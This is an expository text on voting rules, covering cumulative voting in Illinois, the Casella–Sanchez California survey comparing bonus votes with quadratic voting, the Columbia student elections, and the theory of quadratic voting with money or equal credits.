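Sawyer and MacRae (1962), in *Game Theory and Cumulative Voting in Illinois*, treated such nominations as a game between the two parties. They assumed that each party would follow the minimax loss rule, working out the most it could lose with each possible number of candidates, given what the other party might do, and picking the number that makes this loss smallest. In the table, the majority should nominate two candidates, which guarantees it two seats. The minority should avoid nominating three, which could leave it with no seats. Nominating either one or two guarantees it a seat, and two does better if the majority nominates too many.

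The best number of candidates to nominate depends on the parties' strengths. If a minority with 35 percent of the voters nominated two candidates against the majority's three, each would get 52.5 votes against 65 for each majority candidate, and both would lose. A single candidate would get 105 votes and be sure of a seat. A minority needs more than 25 percent of the voters to be sure of one seat, and more than 40 percent to win two from a majority that nominates three. Because these limits apply to whichever party is in the minority, they and the halfway point divide the possible vote shares into six ranges, so Sawyer and MacRae needed six tables like the one above.

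To use the right table, a party committee had to forecast its vote, as the Liberals in Birmingham had failed to do. Forecasting was easier in Illinois, where a party's share of the vote in one election correlated at 0.82 with its share in the previous one. The legislature, in breach of the state constitution, did not redraw the districts between 1902 and 1954, the period Sawyer and MacRae studied, so the same committee faced the same district every two years. Birmingham's leaders had about four weeks and the results of a different kind of election to work with.

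Some of the parties' behavior matches the theory. In more than 1,500 district elections, a party with three-quarters of the vote never nominated fewer than two candidates. This is a weak test, because hardly any theory would predict that such a dominant party would nominate only one. Districts where a party had between 60 and 75 percent of the vote are a better test. If the party's votes split evenly, it can nominate a third candidate there without risking a seat, and it wins a third seat if the minority nominates more than one candidate. Yet majority parties rarely nominated three, even where they could probably have won all three seats.

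Sitting members had reason to object to a third nominee, who would compete with them for the same supporters' votes. The theory is about how many seats a party wins, but a member cares most about keeping their own. Sawyer and MacRae note that two incumbents could combine against a newcomer, so they expected more of this pressure against a third nominee in a safe district than against a second nominee in an evenly divided one. Nominating two candidates suited both a cautious party and two incumbents protecting their seats, so in most districts the nominations fit either explanation.

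### Three candidates for three seats

If the majority nominates two candidates and the minority one, neither party can gain by changing only its own number of candidates, as long as the minority has more than a quarter of the voters. In the example above, the majority would still win two seats if it ran a third candidate, and the minority would still win one if it ran a second. The two parties can therefore end up with three candidates for three seats without any agreement. Still, parties sometimes made informal two-to-one deals and pressured anyone who might spoil them, according to a commentary from the Cato Institute. The courts also allowed party committees to limit the number of nominees.

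Between 1916 and 1934, voters had no choice in 55 percent of the 510 district contests for the Illinois House. As late as the 1960s, according to the notes to the *History of cumulative voting*, more than two-fifths of the districts had no competition. The way people spread their votes in such a district made no difference, because all three candidates won whether everyone gave all their votes to the same one or one vote to each.

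Voters had more influence in the primaries. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could cumulate their votes in primaries too, and these offered a greater choice of candidates than primaries in other states. Some scholars thought this made up for the lack of choice in general elections. A party's supporters could use a primary to show how much they wanted a particular nominee, but the party committee had usually decided beforehand whether to nominate one candidate or two.

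The system gave the two main parties seats roughly in proportion to their votes, as its founders wanted. From 1920 to 1968, excluding 1964, when all Illinois House candidates ran statewide, Republican presidential candidates won an average of 51.6 percent of the Illinois vote. Republicans won 53.2 percent of the seats in the Illinois House and 57.3 percent of the state's seats in Congress, which came from single-member districts. In 1928 Herbert Hoover won 57 percent of the state's vote, and his party won 60 percent of the Illinois House seats and 79 percent of the congressional seats. The State Senate split at least 60 to 40 in 20 of the 31 sessions after 1920, while the Illinois House split more unevenly than that in only four.

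These balanced results came largely from how many candidates each party nominated. If every district elects two members of its stronger party and one of its weaker party, a party that is stronger in a share f of the districts wins (1 + f)/3 of all seats, which is always between one-third and two-thirds. The 1928 congressional results suggest that the Republicans were the stronger party in about 79 percent of the state. The formula gives them 60 percent of the House, which is what they got, though the comparison is rough because congressional and state districts had different boundaries. Averaged over 1920 to 1968, the formula gives 52.4 percent, against an actual 53.2. The House would have looked much the same even if no voter had cumulated votes, as long as the stronger party in each district kept nominating two candidates and the weaker party one.

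Smaller parties did much worse. In 1906 the Prohibition, Socialist and Labor parties together won 15 percent of the votes but only three seats, less than 2 percent of the House. Most scholars who studied the system still approved of it on balance. They found that the second party was not overrepresented, and that the House was no more likely than those of other midwestern states to lack a working majority. In IVN's *Cumulative Voting*, an advocate of voting reform argues that the system worked because the parties limited themselves to at most two candidates. If he is right, its success depended on a practice that often left voters without a choice.

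### The bullet vote and the end of the system

Illinois's 1970 constitution barred parties from limiting themselves to fewer than two nominees in a district. After that, most districts had at least four candidates for three seats. Defending the system in 1976, State Representative Arthur Telcser noted that every district had been contested in 1974, and thought the new rule had virtually ended the parties' deals.

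With four candidates and three seats, plumping could decide who lost. Candidates called it "the bullet vote". In the earlier example of a district with 58 majority and 42 minority voters, suppose that each party nominates two candidates. If both parties divide their votes evenly, the majority's candidates get 87 votes each and the minority's get 63. But if majority voters strongly prefer Smith to their other candidate, Jones, and give Smith 112 votes and Jones 62, Jones finishes last and the minority wins two seats. By showing whom they care about, the majority's voters have lost their party a seat. Harris had faced the same danger with Bright in 1868.

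Party leaders therefore had a reason to discourage plumping, while each candidate had a reason to ask for it. In *The great debate over Illinois' unique system of electing legislators*, David Kenney (1976) complained that candidates competed more with their own running mates than with the other party, and often ran them down to win bullet votes. Kenney, a political scientist who had been a delegate to the constitutional convention, also thought most voters did not understand the system. Some did not know that it applied in primaries, and others thought it applied to other offices. He added that incumbents did not mind the confusion much, since they could rely on bullet votes from their strongest supporters.

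How strongly voters felt mattered most in these races, in the primaries and in the London boroughs with weak parties, though voters there also considered which candidates they thought were safe. In Birmingham in 1870 and 1873, and in more than half of the Illinois contests between 1916 and 1934, the number of candidates that party leaders chose to run largely determined how many votes each candidate got and who won. Strong feelings could still bring people to the polls, as they probably did for the church party in 1870.

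Illinois voters ended cumulative voting on November 4, 1980, for reasons that had little to do with how it counted votes. The legislature had voted itself a large pay rise in 1978, and the anger over it led to the Cutback Amendment, according to *Fair representation voting in Illinois* by FairVote, a group that campaigns for proportional voting. The amendment cut the House from 177 members to 118 and replaced the three-member districts with single-member ones. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance reports that supporters campaigned on the slogan "Fire 59 lousy politicians with one shot." About 69 percent of those who voted on the amendment approved it, according to The Public i, an Illinois community newspaper. Voters had to accept or reject the smaller House and the end of cumulative voting together. When the state had asked them about cumulative voting separately ten years earlier, they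 had kept it by about five votes to four.

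## Four California propositions: do votes follow stated importance?

Nobody asked voters in Birmingham or Illinois how much they cared about each candidate, so historians can't compare their ballots with stated importance. A survey can ask people both how they would vote and how much each decision matters to them. In 2016 Casella and Sanchez did this with 647 Californians, using four propositions that might have appeared on the state's ballot that November. Some respondents voted under a version of storable votes and the others under a version of quadratic voting, both simple enough to use without training.

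### Why a single bonus vote is enough

The storable-votes ballot followed a design for large electorates from *A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda* (Casella and Gelman, 2008). Suppose each voter gets one ordinary vote on each of four propositions, plus three extra votes to cast on any of them. In a large electorate, when each extra vote counts as one vote, a voter does best to cast all three on the same proposition. If the propositions look alike beforehand, that is the one the voter cares about most. The organisers can get the same result by giving each voter a single bonus vote, which is much easier to explain.

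The bonus vote makes people more likely to win on the proposition they care about most and a little less likely to win on the others, where other people's bonus votes add noise. Suppose intensities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and nobody knows in advance how popular each proposition will be. A voter's highest intensity among four propositions then averages 80, while the average intensity is 50. By Casella and Gelman's formula, the expected gain over a coin toss with the bonus vote is (4 × 50 + 80) / (5 × 50) = 1.12 times the gain with majority rule.

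This is 12 percent of a very small number, because two large camps of similar size that care equally on average have almost the same total at stake. The bonus vote helps more when one side cares more. Casella and Gelman consider an electorate that splits evenly on every proposition, with supporters who tend to care more than opponents. Under majority rule, each proposition is then as likely to fail as to pass, while with bonus votes the propositions almost always pass, as they should. Casella and Gelman cite a study by the economist John Matsusaka of more than 800 California propositions from 1912 to 1989, which found that evenly split electorates are common.

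Giving voters several extra votes of different sizes, with no more than one allowed on any proposition, can work better than a single bonus vote. With five propositions and equally likely intensities, these votes would beat majority rule by 11 percent on the same measure, compared with 5 percent for a single bonus vote. But the right sizes depend on how intensities vary, which organisers rarely know.

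The advice to back one's top issue also assumes that voters can't tell which contests will be close. *Protecting Minorities in Large Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2010) describes a case in which they can. If some contests are more lopsided than others, but the two sides of each contest care equally, everyone puts the bonus vote on the contest they expect to be closest, so the bonus votes don't show voters' priorities.

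### The four propositions and the two ballots

In March 2016, Casella and Sanchez asked 94 Californians about ten proposed measures and kept four that seemed unlikely to end in a landslide, that some people felt strongly about, and that most people could understand.

| Proposition | What it would do | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bilingual education | Allow bilingual classes in public schools again | Passed in November |
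| Immigration | Make state police check immigration status after an infraction and report undocumented immigrants to federal authorities | Did not reach the ballot |
| Teachers' tenure | Raise the experience required for tenure from two years to five | Did not reach the ballot |
| Public vote on bonds | Require voters' approval for public infrastructure projects above $2 billion | Failed in November |

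In May they recruited 647 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Respondents first said whether they were for or against each proposition, or abstained. Then they divided 100 points among the four to answer the question "How important is this issue to you?" Examples explained that importance had nothing to do with which side a person was on. Respondents then saw the ranking their points implied and could change it.

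Next, the computer assigned each person at random to one of the two ballots. In the bonus-vote group, the answers people had already given counted as ordinary votes, and each person chose one proposition to receive an extra vote of the same weight. In the quadratic group, each person chose one of four colors:

| Color | Number of votes | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 1 | 4 |
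| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Red | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Nobody could put two votes on the same proposition, so a person who chose yellow voted on only two of the four. The weights closely follow the quadratic rule, under which someone with four credits could cast one vote of weight 2, two of weight 1.41 or three of weight 1.15. Casella and Sanchez rounded the last two weights up. Unlike a true quadratic ballot, theirs did not let people cast a strong vote on one issue and a weak vote on another.

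Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organisation working in favor of any proposition that passed under the group's rule, so the votes had small real consequences, while the points had none. They dropped people who did not finish, who failed an attention check, or who put their bonus or red vote on a proposition they had abstained on. This left 306 people in the bonus-vote group and 313 in the quadratic group.

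### How closely the votes followed the points

In the bonus-vote group, 74 percent of people put the extra vote on the proposition they had given the most points. If they had chosen at random, about 25 percent would have done so. Casella and Sanchez also fitted a simple model in which each person follows one of four habits. With it, they attribute 63 percent of the choices to backing the top issue, 23 percent to chance, 9 percent to picking one of the two education measures because it was familiar, and 4 percent to picking the closest contest.

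People in the quadratic group put too much of their voting budget on too few issues. The theoretical shares below assume that people thought each of their votes was equally likely to matter.

| Color chosen | Share of people | Share recommended by theory |
|---|---|---|
| Red (one issue) | 40% | 24% |
| Yellow (two issues) | 35% | 35% |
| Green (three issues) | 16% | 28% |
| Blue (four issues) | 9% | 13% |

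If the four contests are equally likely to be close, a voter should multiply each vote's weight by the points for that issue and choose the color with the largest total. For someone whose points are 70, 10, 10 and 10, red is best, with 140 to yellow's 120. With points of 40, 30, 20 and 10, green is best at 108, and red totals only 80. On this measure, red beats yellow only if the top issue has more than three times as many points as the runner-up. Casella and Sanchez use a slightly different test, choosing the color whose weights are closest to the exact quadratic ballot. Their test recommends red above a ratio of about 2.35, so 24 percent is, if anything, a high benchmark. According to the researchers' model, respondents switched to red at a ratio of only about 1.33, and about half the time their choice of color did not fit even that pattern.

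After choosing a color, people put their votes on their highest-scoring propositions 79 percent of the time, the model estimates. So the ballots usually showed what people cared about most, but exaggerated how much more they cared about it than about the other propositions. Perhaps people liked the idea of a strong vote, or did not notice how much total weight they were giving up. The survey data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

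### Immigration, the closest and most important issue

The immigration measure was the closest contest in both groups and also the one people cared about most. It received the most points, the most bonus votes (97 out of 306) and the most red votes (45). A strategic voter should be more willing to cast a bonus vote on it because the contest was close, but less willing because many others were doing the same.

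In Casella and Gelman's theory, if a share s of voters will put the bonus vote on one proposition and a share r on another, and both electorates are evenly split, a voter should choose the first only if they care about it more than √((1 + 3s) / (1 + 3r)) times as much as about the second. In the California survey, 32 percent of bonus votes went to immigration and 20 percent to the bonds measure, which gives a ratio of 1.1. The crowding of bonus votes on immigration would therefore have changed the best choice only for people who cared almost equally about the two. A belief that one contest was much closer could have mattered far more, but the survey did not ask people what result they expected before they voted. Because immigration was both the closest contest and the top priority of many respondents, their bonus votes on it give little evidence of whether they chose it for its closeness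 or its importance.

Casella and Sanchez (2019), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, an earlier version of the study, report the totals in the bonus-vote group:

| Proposition | People for | People against | Points for | Points against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual education | 146 | 134 | 4,350 | 2,836 |
| Immigration | 125 | 129 | 4,340 | 3,468 |
| Teachers' tenure | 126 | 155 | 3,129 | 4,061 |
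| Public vote on bonds | 139 | 114 | 3,779 | 2,694 |

On three of the propositions, the larger side also had more points. On immigration, opponents won by four votes, although supporters had 872 more points.

These totals give the realised share of surplus, (W − R) / (W* − R), where W is the welfare that the rule produces, R is welfare under random decisions and W* is the highest possible. Welfare here is the sum of the winners' points. It would have been 16,530 if the side with more points had won every time, and it was 15,658 under majority rule. Coin tosses would have produced 14,328 on average, half of all the points. Majority rule therefore gained 1,330 points over chance out of a possible 2,202, a realised share of 60.4 percent. It picked the side with fewer points on one of the four propositions, and that lost almost 40 percent of the surplus because random decisions already do fairly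 well when the two sides have similar totals.

With the bonus votes counted, the immigration measure failed by 181 to 170, a wider margin than before. The bonus votes should have corrected the earlier result, since supporters cared more about the measure. Opponents cast 52 bonus votes on it and supporters cast 45. These opponents had given the issue 43.7 points on average, and these supporters had given it 55.9.

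Forty-three respondents account for this. Twenty-three ranked immigration first but put the bonus vote elsewhere, and 16 of them were supporters. The other 20 put the bonus vote on immigration without ranking it first, and 14 of them were opponents. If all 43 had cast the bonus vote according to their own points, the measure would have passed by 180 to 174. Casella and Sanchez could not rule out that the imbalance was chance, and it may well have been. Even when three-quarters of voters put the bonus vote on their top issue, the mistakes of the rest can decide a close contest if they mostly help one side.

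In the quadratic group, opponents of the immigration measure had slightly more points than supporters, 4,269 to 4,137, so majority rule already gave the right result on all four propositions. The quadratic ballot gave the same results, although the immigration tally was close, at 124.6 to 124.4.

### Ten thousand simulated elections

Neither ballot changed any outcome, but this is weak evidence about the rules. Each person's votes on the four propositions come from one budget, so each group supplies only a single election. Casella and Sanchez therefore used a statistical technique called the bootstrap. They drew 306 people at random from the 306 in the bonus-vote group, putting each person back after drawing them, so that some appeared several times and others not at all. They then held an election among the people drawn, using each person's actual opinions, points and votes, and compared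 the result with majority rule. They repeated the whole process 10,000 times, and did the same for the 313 people in the quadratic group.

The researchers ran these elections under four assumptions about behavior. Under rule A, people voted as they had in the survey, and under rule B, they followed the habits the researchers' models had estimated. Under rule C, everyone voted as theory recommends, and under rule D, they did so half the time and chose at random the other half. In the next table, the columns headed "harmful" show how often total welfare fell below its level under majority rule, among elections in which the minority won at least one proposition.

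| Behavior | Bonus vote: minority wins | Bonus vote: share of surplus | Bonus vote: harmful | Quadratic: minority wins | Quadratic: share of surplus | Quadratic: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: as in the survey | 35% | 80% | 28% | 35% | 98% | 36% |
| B: estimated habits | 33% | 87% | 5% | 29% | 98% | 38% |
| C: theory | 41% | 92% | 2% | 27% | 99.6% | 14% |
| D: half theory, half random | 29% | 84% | 10% | 28% | 98% | 35% |

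On average over the four rules, a minority won at least one proposition in 35 percent of the bonus-vote elections and 30 percent of the quadratic ones. The bonus vote realised 85 percent of the surplus, against 71 percent for majority rule among the same people. Quadratic voting realised 98 percent, against 94 percent for majority rule. When the researchers simulated people who placed their votes at random, average welfare was the same as under majority rule, so the gains came from votes that followed the points.

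Quadratic voting did harm more often because majority rule left little to improve. Among elections with a minority win, averaged over the four rules, welfare was lower than under majority rule in 31 percent of the quadratic elections and 11 percent of the bonus-vote elections. But the bonus vote's lower rate depends on the assumption about behavior. With the votes people actually cast, 28 percent of its elections with a minority win were harmful, because the simulations copied the lopsided mistakes on immigration.

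The two groups also differed, although chance alone had decided who was in which. On immigration alone, majority rule captured 24 percent of the surplus in the simulations from the bonus-vote group and 85 percent in those from the quadratic group. To compare the rules fairly, Casella and Sanchez pooled all 619 people and simulated both ballots for everyone. They could no longer use Rule A, because each person had used only one of the ballots, so the figures are averages over the other three rules.

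| | Majority rule | Bonus vote | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections with a minority win | 0% | 18% | 34% |
| Realised share of surplus | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| Harmful, among elections with a minority win | – | 14% | 13% |

Quadratic voting looks better here, mainly because it let minorities win in many cases where the gain was small. But the differences in average surplus between the two rules and majority rule are not statistically significant, either here or in the separate groups. Simulating 10,000 elections removes the simulation noise but not the uncertainty from asking only a few hundred people. With the same ballot and the same three rules of behavior, the frequency of minority wins under the bonus vote fell from about 34 percent to 18 percent when the quadratic group's members joined the pool. The 35 percent figure is therefore specific to one sample of 306 people, and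 a different sample could easily produce half as many minority wins.

In the pooled elections with a minority win, both rules usually spread satisfaction more evenly than majority rule. The researchers measured each person's satisfaction by adding up the points they had given to the propositions they won. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, was lower than under majority rule in 75 percent of these elections with the bonus vote and 85 percent with quadratic voting. The researchers also tried adding four ordinary votes to the quadratic ballot, one for each proposition, to dilute the influence of people who spend everything on one. In simulations from the quadratic group, this reduced the share of elections with a minority win from 30 to 19 percent and the share of those wins that were harmful from 31 to 18 percent, with almost no effect on average surplus.

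### Student elections at Columbia

Casella and colleagues had tried the same approach ten years earlier, in a real election. In the spring of 2006, they attached a short questionnaire to the student elections at two Columbia University schools, the School of General Studies and Columbia College. They used only contests between two candidates or party lists, three in one school and four in the other. Students rated how much they cared about each contest from 1 to 10 and said where they would put a bonus vote if they had one. Anonymous codes linked these answers to the students' actual votes. There were 276 usable responses from General Studies and 502 from the College.

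In General Studies, 89 percent of respondents put the bonus vote on a contest they had given their highest score, and in the College 81 percent did. These shares are higher than the 74 percent in California, but the comparison is loose because a student could give the same top score to several contests, and one contest in each school overshadowed the rest. In General Studies, the race for president attracted 208 of the 276 bonus votes.

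The General Studies questionnaire also asked who would win. More than 80 percent of respondents made a prediction about the presidency, and about half of them picked the wrong winner. A quarter expected the losing candidate to win by a large margin. People who know this little about the race can hardly aim their votes at the closest contest, and the researchers' model attributes only 1 percent of the bonus votes in General Studies and 4 percent in the College to that motive. It attributes about a third to a pull towards the most prominent contest. The motives overlap here too, because the prominent contests were fairly close and students may have known it. In the College, half of the bonus votes for a one-year senate seat, the closest contest, came from students who cared more about something else. There was no such pattern in General Studies.

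The bonus vote would not have changed any result. The researchers ran the same kind of simulation as in California, and the most revealing contest was for academic affairs representative in the College. One candidate led among respondents by 230 votes to 195, but the trailing candidate's supporters gave the contest a higher average score (6.1 against 4.9) and cast more bonus votes (38 against 30). The trailing candidate won between 9 and 28 percent of the simulated elections, depending on how people used the bonus vote, but should have won about 40 percent based on the students' scores.

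In College elections where a minority won at least one contest, total welfare rose between 86 and 96 percent of the time. In General Studies, where the two sides of the close contests cared roughly equally, it rose at most 72 percent of the time, and average welfare fell slightly when the simulation used the students' stated choices. As the theory predicts, the bonus vote helped where one side cared more and did little otherwise.

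The respondents were not typical voters, however. They abstained less than other students, and among all College voters the academic affairs contest was a landslide, 1,060 to 634. The bonus votes also did not count. The California survey improved on this by attaching money to the outcomes and using the kind of propositions Casella designed the rule for.

### How good a yardstick are the points?

Every welfare figure in the California survey depends on the points people gave, and they were not rewarded for accuracy. Casella and Sanchez considered paying them. The simplest scheme would have paid people according to the points they gave to propositions on which their side won, but people would then have shifted points towards propositions on which they expected their side to win easily. The researchers thought methods without this flaw would be too cumbersome for an online survey.

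The votes may have matched the points partly because people were staying consistent with what they had just said. They gave their points, saw a summary of their own priorities, confirmed it, and then voted in the same sitting. Someone with no strong views could have invented a ranking and stuck to it a few minutes later. The 74 percent figure could therefore overstate how well a bonus vote would reflect priorities in a real referendum, where nobody asks voters to rank the issues first. It could also be too low if people take more care when a law depends on their vote.

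Some evidence suggests that unpaid answers of this kind predict what people do. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) asked a representative sample of Americans about ten policies, randomly assigning them to three groups. One group rated how strongly they favored or opposed each policy, and a second also rated how important each was to them personally. The third spread 100 credits over the ten policies, with n votes on a policy using n² credits. Respondents could then act on their views, for example by donating to a group that campaigned for gun control or writing to a senator about the minimum wage. Both the importance ratings and the credits were better than the favor-oppose scale alone at identifying who acted, and the credits gave the most consistent improvement.

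Cavaillé and colleagues think that a budget helps because people can't claim to care strongly about everything. On an ordinary scale, a loyal Democrat may say that abortion rights are extremely important because Democrats are supposed to think so. The 100 points in California also limit such claims, though each extra unit of importance uses the same number of points, so they are probably a better guide than separate ratings would have been. Cavaillé and colleagues also point out that if the budget is too tight, people may cut votes from some issue more or less at random to free up credits for another.

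Their test shows who cares more about a given policy, but welfare in the California votes depends on how much a person gains if a proposition goes their way. The survey asked how important the issue was, which can differ from that gain. A person may think immigration matters enormously but doubt that the immigration proposition would change anything.

The points also showed only how much people cared about each proposition relative to the other three. Someone who cared mainly about taxes and hardly about these propositions still had 100 points to give, the same as a teacher whose career depended on the tenure rules. The researchers gave everyone the same total so that nobody could gain influence over the welfare measure by using bigger numbers, but it is disputed whether points scaled this way measure welfare. People who abstained on a proposition lost the points they had given it, so they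 counted for less. In the bonus-vote group, this removed about 6 percent of all points.

Students at Columbia could give each contest any score up to 10, so the researchers could check whether scaling each student's scores to the same sum changed which candidate's supporters cared more in total. The result was the same in all seven contests, although in the academic affairs contest the two sides' totals were almost equal. This is reassuring, but a scale that stops at 10 cannot show that one student cares a hundred times as much as another.

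## Quadratic voting: from votes bought with money to equal credits

The best-known theorem about quadratic voting concerns votes that people buy with money, and payments in dollars can show that one person cares a hundred times as much as another. But the Californians in the survey and the Colorado legislators who tried the rule in 2019 spent a fixed budget of credits that had no other use. Replacing money with such a budget removes a step on which the theorem depends.

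### Points, dollars and points again

The squared price is older than quadratic voting. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) credits the economists Theodore Groves and John Ledyard with first suggesting it for collective decisions, in a scheme for people who know one another's preferences. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser then applied it to points in a 1979 working paper. Their scheme sets amounts instead of deciding yes-or-no questions. Suppose a town announces a plan for parks and roads and gives each resident 100 points. Residents can ask for any increases or decreases whose squares add up to no more than 100. One resident might ask for 8 more acres of park, which uses 64 points, and 6 fewer miles of road, which uses the other 36. The town adds up all the requests, revises the plan and asks again, until the requests cancel out.

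The use of money has a different origin. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, trace it to William Vickrey's 1961 work on auctions and Edward Clarke's 1971 work on public goods. The principle is that people have no reason to exaggerate if they must pay for the harm that their claims do to everyone else.

The harm a voter can expect to cause others grows with the square of the value she claims. Suppose she says a yes is worth $10 to her, and her claim turns a no into a yes that costs everyone else, taken together, $6. She doesn't know their loss in advance, but if all small losses are equally likely, her $10 claim changes the result whenever the loss is between $0 and $10, and the average harm is then $5. If she claims $20, she is twice as likely to change the result, and the average harm when she does is $10,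 so the harm she can expect to cause is four times as large.

Kenneth Arrow and others had designed payments of this kind in the 1970s, but the organisers had to know what voters believed about one another. In 2013, Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang proposed a version that required only the number of voters and the spread of their valuations. Weyl had already suggested a simpler rule in 2012 that let people buy x votes for x² dollars and required no estimates. Voters then buy votes in proportion to what a decision is worth to them, which is enough for a yes-or-no decision, so they don't have to report the value itself.

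### Why no other power will do

If each vote has a probability p of changing the outcome and the outcome is worth v dollars to the voter, buying x votes brings an expected net gain of pvx − x², which is largest when x = pv/2. If all voters have the same p, each buys votes in proportion to their v, so the side with more dollars at stake gets more votes. In Posner and Weyl's park example, 10,000 supporters have $1,000,000 at stake and 11,000 opponents have $22,000, so the park wins by about 45 votes to one.

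Any other power exaggerates or flattens the differences in intensity, as it did on the single ballot with the park, the library and the bus line. When many people's votes are added up, the wrong side sometimes wins. Imagine two towns, each made up of many identical groups of neighbors. In the first town, each group has one person who would gain $100 from a proposal and four who would lose $30 each, so the proposal should fail because the losses total $120. In the second, each group has one person who would gain $100 and two who would lose $40 each, so it should pass because the losses total $80. The table gives the votes for and against in each group, leaving out the common multiplier.

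| Price of x votes | Votes proportional to | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to the power 1.5 | v squared | 10,000 to 3,600: passes wrongly | 10,000 to 3,200: passes |
| x squared | v | 100 to 120: fails | 100 to 80: passes |
| x cubed | square root of v | 10 to 21.9: fails | 10 to 12.6: fails wrongly |

The same thing happens with every power other than two. With a lower power, a few strong preferences can defeat a larger total of mild ones, and with a higher power, many mild preferences can defeat a larger total of strong ones. Lalley and Weyl explain that a voter stops buying when the price of the next fraction of a vote equals p times v. For votes to be proportional to v, that marginal price must rise in proportion to the votes already bought, which happens only when the total price rises with the square of the votes.

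### The theorem, and the rare extremist

The argument so far assumes that everyone has the same p. Lalley and Weyl show that this is not quite true in equilibrium, but that the result still holds. In their model, each of N voters knows their own valuation and the distribution from which everyone's valuation is independently drawn. Valuations have a lower and an upper limit, and a near-tie in votes produces an in-between outcome. They prove that in every equilibrium, the expected share of welfare lost through wrong decisions approaches zero as the electorate grows.

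If the average valuation is exactly zero, so that the two sides have equal stakes on average, everyone buys votes very nearly in proportion to their valuation. The number of votes each person buys shrinks with the fourth root of N, so in an electorate 10,000 times as large, each person buys a tenth as many.

More often, average opinion leans one way. Suppose most of the value is on the yes side, and the most passionate opponent the distribution allows would gain $10,000 from a no. That person would pay up to $10,000 to reverse the result, which buys 100 votes. If the yes side led by only 20 votes, anyone who would gain more than $400 from a no could profitably overturn it, and a large electorate would have many such people. If it led by 1,000, nobody could profitably overturn it, so nobody would have a reason to buy votes and the lead would not exist. The lead therefore settles at about 100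 votes, whether the electorate has ten thousand people or ten million. With a million voters, that averages a ten-thousandth of a vote each, which costs about a millionth of a cent.

Occasionally the electorate includes someone at the very end of the range of valuations, who buys about 100 votes and roughly cancels the lead. The chance of this is inversely proportional to N, so in a large electorate it barely reduces expected welfare. But it affects how everyone else votes. The result is almost never close without an extremist, so ordinary voters buy their small fractions of a vote as insurance against one. Their votes follow their valuations, but the extremist's do not, because someone who cares only slightly less buys a tiny fraction of one vote instead of 100.

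*Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to choices among several options, where voters can also buy votes against an option. In its numerical example, 300 people choose among three options. About half value them at 3, 2 and 0, and the others value them at 0, 2 and 3. The middle option has the largest total value, and the quadratic rule selects it more than 96 percent of the time. It would get no votes if each person simply voted for their favorite. As the group grows, each person's payment shrinks to zero.

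The result breaks down if voters' beliefs about the closeness of the vote are correlated with their preferences. If supporters of a worse option wrongly believe that the vote is close, while its opponents think the outcome is settled, the supporters buy too many votes and may win. Eguia and colleagues consider this a limitation, and many voters do overestimate their own side's chances. The theorem therefore depends on voters' beliefs about one another even when votes are bought with money.

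### What changes when everyone gets the same credits

Buying votes with money favors the rich. If a tenfold increase in wealth makes each dollar matter a tenth as much to someone, a person with ten times the wealth is willing to pay ten times as much for the same satisfaction, and so buys ten times the votes. Eguia and colleagues decline to recommend their own rule for democratic elections partly for this reason. Posner and fellow legal scholar Nicholas Stephanopoulos proposed instead to give every voter the same number of credits for a series of referendums.

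Credits also change what the votes measure. Assume for the moment that all the decisions are equally likely to be close. With money, a voter buys p/2 times v votes on each decision, and p/2 is the same for everyone. With a budget of B credits, the formula from the start of the report reduces to

votes on a decision = √B × v / S, where S = √(v₁² + v₂² + v₃² + …)

S is the overall size of that person's intensities. Dividing by S makes every ballot the same size, however much the person has at stake. In the money version, all voters faced the same price. With equal credits, the value of what they give up for the same votes differs from voter to voter, because a credit is worth more to someone with a lot at stake than to someone who hardly cares.

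Suppose 40 percent of a town's residents would each gain $400 from a new school and $300 from a park, while the other 60 percent would each lose $40 from the school and $30 from the park. S is 500 for a supporter and 50 for an opponent. With 100 credits, a supporter casts 8 votes for the school and 6 for the park, and an opponent casts the same numbers against them. For every 100 residents, the school gets 320 votes for and 480 against, so it fails, as it would under majority rule. The supporters have $16,000 at stake in the school and the opponents $2,400, so it would have passed easily if residents had bought votes with money.

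Tideman and Plassmann make the same point about Hylland and Zeckhauser's scheme. Its result would generally be efficient in dollar terms only if a point were worth the same number of dollars to everyone, and they think a government could hardly know enough to arrange that. They still find equal points attractive when all the goods at issue are public, because wealth then has no influence and equal points are much easier to arrange than equal wealth.

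In some electorates, equal credits give the same result as money. If S is unrelated to which side people take and to how they divide their concern among the decisions, each side of every vote contains the same mix of people with a lot and a little at stake. In a large electorate the differences in S average out, and the side with more dollars at stake wins. This could be roughly true of a caucus ranking its own party's bills. It is much less likely when one group's livelihood depends on the whole ballot and the other group's does not, which is the case that led people to propose these rules.

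Even if everyone has the same overall size S, the side with less at stake can win when some decisions look closer than others. Suppose everyone has an S of 100 and agrees that a vote on the library is three times as likely to be close as one on the park. The park's supporters would each gain $60 from the park and $80 from the library, while its opponents would each lose $80 from the park and gain $60 from the library. With 100 credits each, a supporter casts 2.4 votes for the park and an opponent casts 4.1 against it. If there are 100 supporters and 70 opponents, the supporters have $6,000 at stake in the park and the opponents $5,600, but the park loses by 284 votes to 243 because the supporters spend too many of their credits on the library. If residents bought votes with money instead, the park would win, because spending on one decision wouldn't reduce what a voter could spend on another.

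### A claim about large groups

*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, by Laura Georgescu and colleagues, formally models the credit version. Voters cast whole numbers of votes for or against several options, and the option with the highest total wins. Voters care only about the outcome, since the credit version has none of the money version's payments and refunds. Because the options compete, the model fits a choice between a park, a library and a bus line better than it fits three separate referendums.

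Georgescu and colleagues claim that the results for money also hold for credits in large groups. They point out that in Eguia and colleagues' analysis each person's payment shrinks towards zero as the group grows. So however small the budget is, nobody in a large enough group will want to exceed it.

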